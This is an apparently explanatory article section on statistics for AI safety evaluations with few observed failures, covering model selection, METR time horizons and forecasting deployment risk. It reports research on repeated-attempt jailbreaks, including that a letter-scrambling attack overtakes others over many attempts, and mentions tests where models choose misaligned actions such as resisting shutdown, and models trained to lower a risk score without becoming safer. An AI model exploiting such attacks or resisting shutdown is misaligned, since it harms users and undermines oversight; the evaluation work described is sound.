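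Analysts often estimate the strength of a penalty from the data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) point out in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* that this estimate is uncertain, and they found the resulting models especially unreliable when samples were small.

Puhr and colleagues report calibration slopes that show how large this uncertainty can be. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, and above 1, they are too close together. The table gives results for 500 observations and small effects, with the ridge penalty chosen by an information criterion, a score that improves with fit and worsens with complexity.

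| Expected events | Method | Average slope | Standard deviation of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Maximum likelihood | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 25 | Tuned ridge | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| 50 | Maximum likelihood | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 50 | Tuned ridge | 1.16 | 0.53 |

Tuned ridge was much closer to the ideal on average, but its result for any one data set was unpredictable. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports similar results from simulations based on 128 cancer patients with 25 events. With three or five events per predictor, every penalised method had better calibration than maximum likelihood, although ridge tended to shrink the predictions too much. The unpredictability of tuning is therefore not a reason to leave out the penalty.

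With three failures, tuning the penalty strength to the data becomes almost arbitrary. If all three failures involve role play, the information criterion used by Puhr and colleagues selects a weak ridge penalty, and the estimated odds ratio is about 80. If only two do, it selects an infinite penalty, and the odds ratio is exactly 1. With the fixed normal prior in the earlier table, the same change moves the odds ratio only from 2.4 to 1.3. An evaluator with this little data should choose one or two features and the penalty strength before the test, and treat the fitted effects as hypotheses to test further.

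### METR's change to its time horizons

A penalty also affected a widely cited measure of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. It fits a separate logistic regression for each AI model, with the logarithm of task length *t* as the only predictor:

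log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*(log *h* − log *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until 3 March 2026 the fit also included a ridge-type penalty on *β*, which METR calls a mistake. The software multiplied the weighted log-likelihood by 10, subtracted *β*<sup>2</sup> and maximised the result. METR raised the multiplier to 100,000, which in practice removed the penalty.

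The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, changed more. The penalty had made the curves too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the estimated horizon. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon instead.

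A few failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, its top-scoring model at the time, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the added successes, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even rare failures there strongly affect the slope, and therefore the estimate for tasks many hours long.

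METR also tried a penalty that pulls the slopes towards their average instead of towards zero. Both penalties reduce complexity, but only this one pulls the slopes towards a plausible value. Predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit kept improving as this penalty got stronger, and were best when every AI model had the same slope. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be a little over eight hours.

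Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. These changes were generally within the confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

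## Can the data choose between models when failures are few?

METR's data contained plenty of successes and failures, so METR could compare penalties by predicting groups of tasks left out of the fit. An evaluator with three failures can score competing models the same way, but the scores will depend almost entirely on where those failures happened to fall and which models the evaluator thought to compare.

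### What the scores estimate

Adding parameters never makes the best fit worse, so the likelihood alone would never favour one rate over twelve. Most model-selection scores try to estimate how well a fitted model would predict new data. For a model with *d* parameters whose highest likelihood is *L*, Akaike's information criterion is

AIC = 2*d* − 2 ln *L*

Lower AIC values are better. A model's *d* fitted parameters partly follow the noise in the sample, so compared with the true parameter values, they raise the log-likelihood of the observed data by about *d*/2 on average and lower that of new data by about the same amount. The 2*d* term in AIC corrects for this gap, but the argument holds only in large samples.

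AICc, the small-sample version of AIC, adds 2*d*(*d* + 1)/(*n* − *d* − 1). With 600 trials, this is about 0.5 for twelve rates and almost nothing for one. The correction comes from regressions with normally distributed errors, where each observation carries similar information. Here *n* counts each of the 597 clean trials as a full observation. If *n* were the number of failures, which is three, the denominator would be zero for a model with two parameters.

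The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = *d* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Unlike AIC, BIC approximates minus twice the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior for the parameters. With 600 trials, each parameter adds 6.4 to BIC, compared with 2 for AIC.

Cross-validation measures prediction directly. The analyst splits the data into parts called folds, fits the model to all but one fold, and adds up the log-probabilities that the fitted model gives to the outcomes in the fold left out. In leave-one-out cross-validation, every observation is its own fold. The score is

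Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *y*<sub>−*i*</sub>)

where *y*<sub>−*i*</sub> is all the data except outcome *i*. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, show how to approximate this from a single Bayesian fit instead of refitting the model *n* times. With Beta priors no approximation is necessary, because leaving out a trial just removes it from the counts.

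WAIC, the score that Luettgau and colleagues suggest for AI evaluations, estimates the same quantity. It takes the log-probability of each observed outcome under the full posterior and subtracts a penalty, the posterior variance of that outcome's log-probability. Vehtari and colleagues found WAIC unreliable when any of these variances exceeds 0.4. If category B has its own rate with a uniform prior, the variance for its single failure is 0.63.

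### Scores for the running example

The table compares a model with one rate for all twelve categories, a model with a separate rate for each, and a model with one rate for category A and another shared by the other eleven. The leave-one-out scores are multiplied by −2 to put everything on the same scale.

| Model | AIC | AICc | BIC | Leave-one-out, uniform priors | Leave-one-out, Beta(1, 99) priors |
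|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 39.8 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Twelve rates | 50.6 | 51.1 | 103.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Category A set apart | 35.4 | 35.4 | 44.2 | 35.4 | 35.5 |

The twelve-rate model's AIC of 50.6 is misleading. The best-fitting rate for each category with no failures is zero, so any future failure there would have a probability of zero. Leave-one-out cross-validation reveals this problem when the rates are fitted without a prior. With B's only failure left out, B's fitted rate is zero, so that failure has a log-probability of minus infinity, the worst possible score. The model with A set apart fails in the same way, because B's failure is the only one outside A.

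A prior prevents this, but it also affects how the models rank. On the same data, the model with twelve rates scores much worse than the model with one under uniform priors, but better under Beta(1, 99) priors.

AIC and BIC also require different amounts of evidence to justify twelve rates. If failures kept occurring in the same proportions, two-thirds in A and one-third in B, AIC would select twelve rates over one after six failures in 1,200 trials, while BIC would do so only after about 25 failures.

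### Setting a category apart after looking

The model that gives category A its own failure rate has the best AIC in the table, 4.4 lower than the one-rate model's. A gap of that size is usually taken to mean that the model is about nine times as well supported. But the evaluator singled out A because it had two failures.

Even if all twelve categories share one failure rate, three failures fall in three different categories only 77% of the time (550/599 × 500/598). In the other 23% of such tests, giving the category with at least two failures its own rate lowers AIC, so an evaluator who searches the categories this way will find a difference that doesn't exist.

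The AIC penalty for the second parameter accounts for estimating A's rate, but not for choosing A from twelve categories. A rough correction adds 2 ln 12, or 5.0, which treats the twelve categories as equally likely to be the exception. This raises the score for the model with a separate rate for A to 40.4, slightly worse than the one-rate model.

Repeating the search makes the problem worse. After setting A apart, the evaluator could also give B its own rate, which lowers AIC to 32.6. This three-parameter model estimates 4% for A, 2% for B and zero for everything else. The twelve-rate model gives the same estimates but has an AIC of 50.6, because AIC penalizes all twelve planned rates but not the search that found the two exceptions.

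McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, study this problem for cross-validation. Even if each model's score is nearly unbiased, the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high. They call the excess selection-induced bias. If *K* candidates are all equally good and the noise in their scores is normal with standard deviation *σ*, the best will appear better than the baseline by about

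*σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>((*K* − ½)/*K*)

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This is 0.7*σ* for two candidates, 1.7*σ* for twelve and 2.6*σ* for a hundred. The formula is only a guide to scale in the running example, because setting apart any of the ten clean categories gives exactly the same score, which is nothing like normal noise.

A model with an inflated score can still be a good choice. In a simulation with 100 observations, McLatchie and Vehtari found that the bias in the selected model's score grew with the number of candidates, yet that model predicted new data almost as well as the best one available. This finding is less reassuring for an evaluator who wants to publish the estimated rates. If the true rate is 0.5% everywhere, the selected model overstates A's rate eightfold.

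*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) shows how much trying many models can raise the best score even when none should beat chance. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should have predicted the labels better than chance. He then tried almost 50 standard analysis pipelines. Their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all twelve sessions, but the best reached 71% with only four.

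### How noisy is cross-validation?

In ten-fold cross-validation, three failures leave at least seven folds without any. In those folds, the model that predicts the lowest failure rate scores best, and a model that predicts no failures gets a perfect score. The total score depends mainly on the one to three folds that contain failures. If the three failures fall in different folds, the one-rate model scores −5.8 in each of those folds and −0.33 in each of the other seven.

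Varoquaux also measured the noise in cross-validation with simulated data, using a classifier whose true accuracy was about 75%. In 90% of cases, the cross-validated accuracy was within about 15 percentage points of the truth with 30 observations, 10 with 100, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. Researchers often estimate this error from the spread of scores across folds, but the folds share most of their training data, and the resulting margins were at most about 70% of the correct width.

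These margins don't apply directly to rare failures, since Varoquaux used two equally common outcomes. Accuracy is also a poor score when failures are rare. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted his simulations to a different score, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The error bars were again often too narrow, even with mild imbalance. With three failures, this score would depend on how just three prompts ranked against the rest.

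Leave-one-out comparisons have similar problems. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) compared regressions with and without an extra predictor in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, using 2,000 simulated data sets per setting and sample sizes from 16 to 1,024. The usual standard error of the difference in scores was mostly too small when the predictor had little effect or the sample was small. They consider this standard error less reliable below about 100 observations, and say that comparing similar models requires more observations.

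The running example has 600 observations, but nearly all the information for comparing models comes from the three failures. With uniform priors, setting A apart improves the leave-one-out log score by 2.2, with a standard error of 3.1. The three failures account for more than 98% of the variation used to compute that standard error. McLatchie and Vehtari advise extra care when two models differ by less than about 4 on this scale.

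Sivula and colleagues point out that when two models make similar predictions, choosing the wrong one reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. This is true for predicting the outcomes of another 600 prompts, since both models predict that most will be clean. But one of these models estimates A's failure rate at 0.5% and the other at 4%, which could lead to different release decisions.

The evaluator could instead leave out a whole category at a time, to test how well a model predicts a kind of harm that nobody has tested yet. Scoring each category's joint outcome gives one score per category. Sivula and colleagues expect the reliability of the comparison to then depend on the number of categories rather than the number of observations. The running example would have twelve scores, only two of them from categories with failures.

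### A comparison with enough data

*Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) compares pooling models for crashes on about 120,000 Ohio road segments in seven road classes. A model that partially pooled the classes had a leave-one-out log score 4,780 higher than a complete-pooling model, which ignored differences between classes. The standard error was 225, so the gap was about 21 standard errors. The study didn't fit separate models for each class, on the grounds that every class had plenty of data, so the result is evidence against complete pooling but doesn't show that partial pooling is better than estimating each class separately.

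The study also changed its model after looking at the data. Checks showed that the first version overpredicted crashes by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 on the busiest roads and the longest segments. Letting the effect of traffic vary by road class, and estimating the effect of segment length, raised the score by another 9,394, with a standard error of 238. Choosing the best of a handful of models could not plausibly produce a gain that large by itself. Changing a model after looking at the data is therefore much less risky when there is enough data to show clearly whether the change improved the model.

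### What one response per prompt cannot show

With enough prompts, an evaluator could tell whether categories differ in failure rate. Telling whether individual prompts differ requires repeated responses to the same prompt, however many prompts are tested.

In a Beta-binomial model with a separate rate for each prompt, the chance that a single response fails is *m* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the mean of the Beta distribution. With one response to each of *n* prompts and *k* failures, the likelihood is

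*m*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

This is the likelihood of the one-rate model, with *m* in place of *p*. The strength *a* + *b* does not appear in it, so the strength is not identifiable: the model fits the data equally well however much it assumes the prompts differ.

AIC is 41.8 for this Beta-binomial model and 39.8 for the one-rate model, because the extra parameter adds 2 without improving the fit. An evaluator could easily misread the one-rate model's lower AIC as evidence that the prompts are alike. The Beta-binomial model fitted better in the GAIA comparison by Luettgau and colleagues, but those data included repeated attempts at each task.

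Sampling a second response to each prompt makes the correlation between responses to the same prompt identifiable, but rare failures still provide little evidence about it. At an average failure rate of 0.5%, the chance that both responses to a prompt fail is 0.0025% if all prompts have the same failure rate, and 0.25% if the correlation is 0.5. Even with a correlation of 0.5, there is a 47% chance that none of 300 prompts fails twice.

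### Alternatives to letting the data choose

An evaluator who fixes the model before the test avoids selection bias. If the plan had named category A in advance, perhaps because an earlier version was weak there, two of three failures in A would be fairly strong evidence that A has a higher failure rate, because with equal rates at least two of the three would fall in A only 1.9% of the time. The plan should also fix the priors and the cut-off for any tail the evaluator intends to extrapolate.

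The drawback is that the main analysis can't adapt to a surprise, but the evaluator can follow up with a new test. A test of 200 new prompts from category A would have a 96% chance of producing four or more failures if A's true failure rate were 4%, and a 2% chance if it were 0.5%. Such a test would settle the question far better than any further analysis of the original three failures.

Simulating data from the prior can reveal a bad model before the test starts. A model with twelve separate failure rates and uniform priors predicts about 300 failures in 600 trials, which no evaluator expects from a system with safety training. With Beta(1, 99) priors, the same model predicts six failures on average, and three or fewer in 21% of simulated tests.

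Simulation can also test the analysis itself. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* generated artificial crash data in which the exponent relating crashes to traffic was 0.70. A joint model of traffic and crashes recovered this value, while a common two-stage method estimated 0.39, with a narrow interval that excluded 0.70. An evaluator could run the AIC search on simulated one-rate data to learn how often it finds false exceptions. Simulations take extra work, though, and cover only the situations that the evaluator thinks to include.

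When no model is clearly best, Sivula and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions instead of choosing one. Suppose the evaluator gives the one-rate model half the prior probability and splits the other half equally among the twelve models that each set one category apart. With uniform priors on the rates, the one-rate model has a posterior probability of 89%, and the averaged estimate for A is 1.1%. With Beta(1, 99) priors, the probability falls to 43% and the estimate to 0.9%. The averaged estimate is therefore much less sensitive to the priors on the rates than the choice of a single model is.

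Averaging across models doesn't remove selection bias if the evaluator chooses the list of models after seeing the data. Weights based on the AIC values in the earlier table would give 90% to the model that sets A apart, because the list leaves out models that single out any of the other eleven categories. Stacking instead chooses weights to give the combined prediction the best leave-one-out score, but here those weights would depend on the same three failures. An average can also hide important disagreement between models. For example, an averaged estimate of 1.1% for A doesn't show that one model's estimate is above 5%.

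The evaluator can show such disagreements by reporting the upper limit under every plausible model. Category A's limit ranges from 1.3% with one shared rate to 12.1% with separate rates. If the release rule requires a limit below 15%, A passes under all the models. If it requires a limit below 5%, the decision depends on an assumption that the evaluator can't check with the data, and the evaluator should either justify it with outside evidence or test A further.

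The overall failure rate is less sensitive to the choice of model, but it still varies. Its upper limit is 1.3% under the one-rate model, about 1.2% with separate Beta(1, 99) priors and about 3.5% with separate uniform priors, which add an imaginary failure to each of the twelve categories. Someone still has to decide which models are plausible. Always using the highest limit would in practice mean assuming that the categories have nothing in common, and could block the release of a system that is safe enough.

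## How can a small sample be extrapolated to deployment scale?

Even when an evaluator has settled on a failure rate for one trial, a release decision usually depends on what will happen over thousands or millions of uses. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Uncertainty about *p* carries over to the chance of a failure in deployment. With three failures in 600 trials, the exact 95% interval for *p* is 0.10% to 1.45%, so the interval for the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is 10% to 77%. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in *N* further uses is 1 − 0.05<sup>*N*/*n*</sup>. This bound is 26% when *N* is a tenth of *n* and 95% when *N* equals *n*.

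### New prompts and repeated attempts

The formula can be badly wrong when prompts differ in how easily they cause a failure. Suppose their failure rates follow a Beta(0.05, 9.95) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5% and a strength of 10 trials. About 58% of prompts then have failure rates below one in a million, and a small minority cause most of the failures.

If 1,000 users each send a different prompt, differences in failure rate between prompts don't change the chance of at least one failure. Each use draws a new prompt, so its chance of failing is the average, 0.5%, and the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is 99.3%.

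The differences matter a lot if an attacker sends one prompt 1,000 times. The chance of at least one failure is still 99.3% with a common rate, but about 21% for a randomly chosen prompt with the Beta distribution. The table gives this chance for three models with the same average rate of 0.5%.

| Attempts on one prompt | Same rate for every prompt | Beta, strength 100 | Beta, strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
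| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 29% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 70% | 21% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 44% |

For a given average failure rate, the chance of at least one failure is always highest when every prompt has the same failure rate, because further attempts on a prompt that has already failed don't raise that chance. We can't tell which column applies to the running example, because one response per prompt gives no evidence of how strongly failure rates vary between prompts.

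### Why the average follows a power law

A prompt with failure rate *p* gets through *N* attempts without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which falls exponentially as *N* grows. Averaging this over a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution gives the share of prompts that have not yet failed:

B(*a*, *b* + *N*)/B(*a*, *b*) ≈ [Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)] *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and the approximation holds for large *N*. The share falls as a power of *N*, which is much slower than exponential decay. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share by 10<sup>−*a*</sup>, which is 0.89 at a strength of 10 and 0.32 at a strength of 100.

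The power law comes from prompts that rarely fail. After *N* attempts, most prompts that have not yet failed have a failure rate below about 1/*N*. Near zero, the Beta density is proportional to *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>, so the share of prompts with rates below 1/*N* is proportional to *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>.

Researchers had observed such power laws before they had this explanation. Two studies from 2024, one on mathematics problems and one on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from both studies, covering 128 problems and 159 harmful requests, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For each problem or request, this quantity fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. They proved that the average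 follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of single-attempt success rates behaves like *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup> near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does.

Llama 3 8B was the one exception to this pattern. Attacks on it succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no build-up of very resistant requests, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law. An evaluator who assumed a power law for this model would have underestimated the danger.

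Schaeffer and colleagues also compared two ways of estimating the exponent. The usual method fits a straight line to the average success rate on logarithmic axes. Their method fits a distribution to the success rates of the individual problems and derives the exponent from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the relative error, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

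### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta model to predict how many harmful requests an attacker will get answered with a large number of attempts. They call the method SABER. It first fits *a* and *b* to the number of successful attacks on each request in *n* attempts. The evaluator could insert both values into the power law, but Feng and colleagues usually got better results by anchoring the curve to the data. Dividing the power law at *N* by the power law at *n* cancels the constant and leaves

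*U<sub>N</sub>* = *U<sub>n</sub>* (*n*/*N*)<sup>*a*</sup>

where *U* is the share of requests that no attempt has broken. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, about 16% should be unbroken after 1,000. The anchored version takes the level of the curve from the data and only its steepness from the model, so it is less affected if the Beta distribution has the wrong shape.

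The baseline estimates the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is the request's observed success rate. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, this estimate is zero for any *N*. But a request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, and only a 14% chance of none in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested 159 requests from HarmBench with every combination of three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then drew 100 of them and predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve results average 1.66.)

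The ranking of the attack methods also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and capitalization succeeded less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts, the scrambling attack had overtaken the trained model, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other, according to the HarmBench classifier. Someone who tested only one attempt per request would have focused on the attack that was less effective over many attempts.

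SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as six points, and Feng and colleagues list this bias as an open problem. The Beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit check in nine combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues suspect that some combinations had too many requests that broke nearly always or nearly never for a good fit.

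A Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share *π* of requests can never break, so the success rate levels off at 1 − *π*. With 100 attempts per request, an evaluator can hardly distinguish a request that never breaks from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking on each attempt. The distinction barely affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts but greatly affects one for ten million.

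Both judges were language models, and Feng and colleagues checked each forecast against the same judge's verdicts. Because false flags accumulate over repeated attempts, a forecast could correctly predict how often the judge would flag a failure but still be wrong about how often the system would fail.

None of the twelve combinations involved rare failures. According to the fitted averages, the lowest single-attempt success rate was about 3%, or roughly 500 successes among the 15,900 attempts used for fitting. If an evaluator split the running example's 600 trials into ten attempts at each of 60 prompts, and the rates followed the Beta distribution of strength 10, only about two prompts would produce any failure, which is far too few to estimate *a*.

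Allocating attempts unevenly across problems can improve the forecast. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) combines a Beta-binomial fit with a sampling rule that gives a problem with success rate *p* a number of attempts proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>2*k*−1</sup>), where *k* is the number of attempts in the forecast. This is largest at *p* = 1/(2*k*), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts should concentrate on problems that are solved about once in 2,000 attempts. The rule clearly beat equal allocation on synthetic data with many easy problems and a few hard ones, but its benefit was difficult to isolate on the real data sets. The evaluator also has to learn roughly which problems are hard before applying the rule.

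### Extreme values and the choice of threshold

Forecasts for repeated attempts depend on the prompts that hardly ever fail. If many people send different prompts, the evaluator may care more about the opposite end of the distribution, the few prompts that fail most readily. A test of 900 prompts probably contains none as bad as the worst of 90,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that direct evaluation lacks the resolution to measure such tails, so a forecast needs a further assumption.

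Extreme value theory offers one. Take the highest of many independent values and rescale it suitably as the sample grows. If its distribution settles into a stable shape, that shape must belong to one of three families, one of which is the Gumbel distribution. A related result describes all the values above a high threshold. The share of them that exceed the threshold by more than *y* is approximately

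(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)<sup>−1/*ξ*</sup>

This is the generalised Pareto distribution, with scale parameter *σ* and shape parameter *ξ*. A positive *ξ* gives a heavy tail, in which extreme values are relatively common, and a negative *ξ* gives a tail with an upper limit. As *ξ* approaches zero, the formula becomes e<sup>−*y*/*σ*</sup>, an exponential tail, so the logarithm of the share falls linearly with *y*.

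The theory doesn't determine how high the threshold must be. A high threshold leaves the evaluator only a few points to fit, so the forecast varies a lot between samples. A lower threshold reduces this variance by including more points, but it adds bias because some of those points come from the main body of the distribution, where the approximation is poor.

Suppose the evaluator has 900 scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator fits an exponential tail to the highest few scores, using their average distance above the threshold, and forecasts the score that one prompt in 90,000 exceeds. The correct forecast is 4.24. The table gives approximate forecast errors.

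| Highest scores used | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | +0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 200 | +2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Using ten scores works best here. Using 200 gives the most stable forecast but by far the least accurate. An evaluator with real data can't calculate the bias, because the true tail is unknown. Analysts often plot the forecast against the number of scores used and look for a stretch where it stays level, but with few scores, a level stretch can easily appear by chance.

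### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues apply these ideas to elicitation probabilities, which the evaluator has to measure for every test query. They convert each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and can take any value. They then assume that the scores have a straight tail on a logarithmic scale:

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *cψ* + *d*

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, and *c* is negative. They fit *c* and *d* to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed, −(ln *n* + *d*)/*c*, which converts back to a probability.

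On the probability scale, this means that −ln *p* for the worst query falls as a power of *n*. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in *n*, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Small changes in the top scores can change the forecast substantially. If the one-in-1,000 probability were 0.03% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to about 6%.

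The choice of a Gumbel-type tail is partly an educated guess. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the power laws found in training language models, and note that the maxima of many distributions converge to a Gumbel distribution. Neither argument guarantees that a particular model's scores will have a straight tail at the sizes tested.

Their main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each written by a language model. For each query, the researchers calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which they could do without generating any responses. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal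 distribution to −ln *p*.

The straight line's forecasts of the worst query's probability had an average absolute error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit, which is an advantage if underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

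The next table gives average errors on the same logarithmic scale for the main forecasts. The last two rows come from an experiment with 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up a model for an application. In that experiment, the model failed if it chose a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, in a multiple-choice question.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
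|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a probability threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

Both models have two fitted parameters, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. The line leaves out at least 90% of the scores, which raises its variance, but it doesn't require the typical queries and the worst ones to follow the same curve. The log-normal has to match the whole distribution, and typical queries largely determine the fit because there are so many more of them. Its error for the share of queries above a threshold rose from 3.3 with 100 evaluation queries to 4.0 with 1,000, while the line's error fell slightly.

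With less data, the line's advantage can disappear. When 100 queries were used to forecast the worst of 10,000, the line's average error was 2.15 and the log-normal's was 2.10. In a sample that small, the ten highest scores make up the top tenth, which is too broad to count as the extreme tail. The log-normal forecasts also had slightly smaller absolute errors than the line's when Jones and colleagues combined several multiple-choice questions into one score.

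The probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure of harm, since a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword for the substance. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average logarithmic error of only 0.17. This experiment is the most like ordinary red teaming, but it needs many more responses. At 100 responses per query, even a 100-query evaluation takes 10,000, over sixteen times as many as the running example has.

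Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Using only ten scores makes the forecasts sensitive to the particular evaluation set, which may also be too small to reach the extreme tail. They tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, and a deployment of billions of queries would require extrapolating much further. Evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, whereas real attackers adapt. The forecasts also lacked uncertainty intervals, which a decision-maker would want for an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 50.

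### A test on real user prompts

In an independent test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results. They applied the method to user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050 others, which was only about eight times as large.

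Forecast errors have several sources. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, chance variation in the scores makes the forecast noisy, and with ten points plotted in the usual way, it is too high on average. This fits Jones and colleagues' report that their forecasts in a red-teaming application tended to be somewhat too high, increasingly so over longer extrapolations. A curved tail adds a further bias, upwards if the tail is lighter than exponential and downwards if it is heavier. If deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set happens to lack, the forecast is biased downwards, possibly by a lot.

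Evaluators therefore can't assume that errors in these forecasts will be overestimates. But Schwarzer and Niekum's evidence on natural prompts comes from a single collection and a score based on one word, so it doesn't show that forecasts for harmful instructions would usually be too low. For some of their work on the toxic prompts, they fitted the line to the top 50 of 250 scores instead of the top ten, because ten points gave a large error even for an exactly straight tail.

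If a model's scores on common prompts do little to predict its scores on rare ones, a better curve can't make up for the missing inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, and recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

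An evaluator can test the forecast without retraining anything, by fitting the line to a random tenth of the evaluation set and predicting the highest scores in the rest. This would reveal strong curvature within the range of the data, but not a kind of prompt that is missing from the whole set. A kind that makes up one in 2,000 deployed prompts has a 74% chance of being absent from a random sample of 600, but would appear about 500 times in a million uses.

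## When can a better sampling method replace model assumptions?

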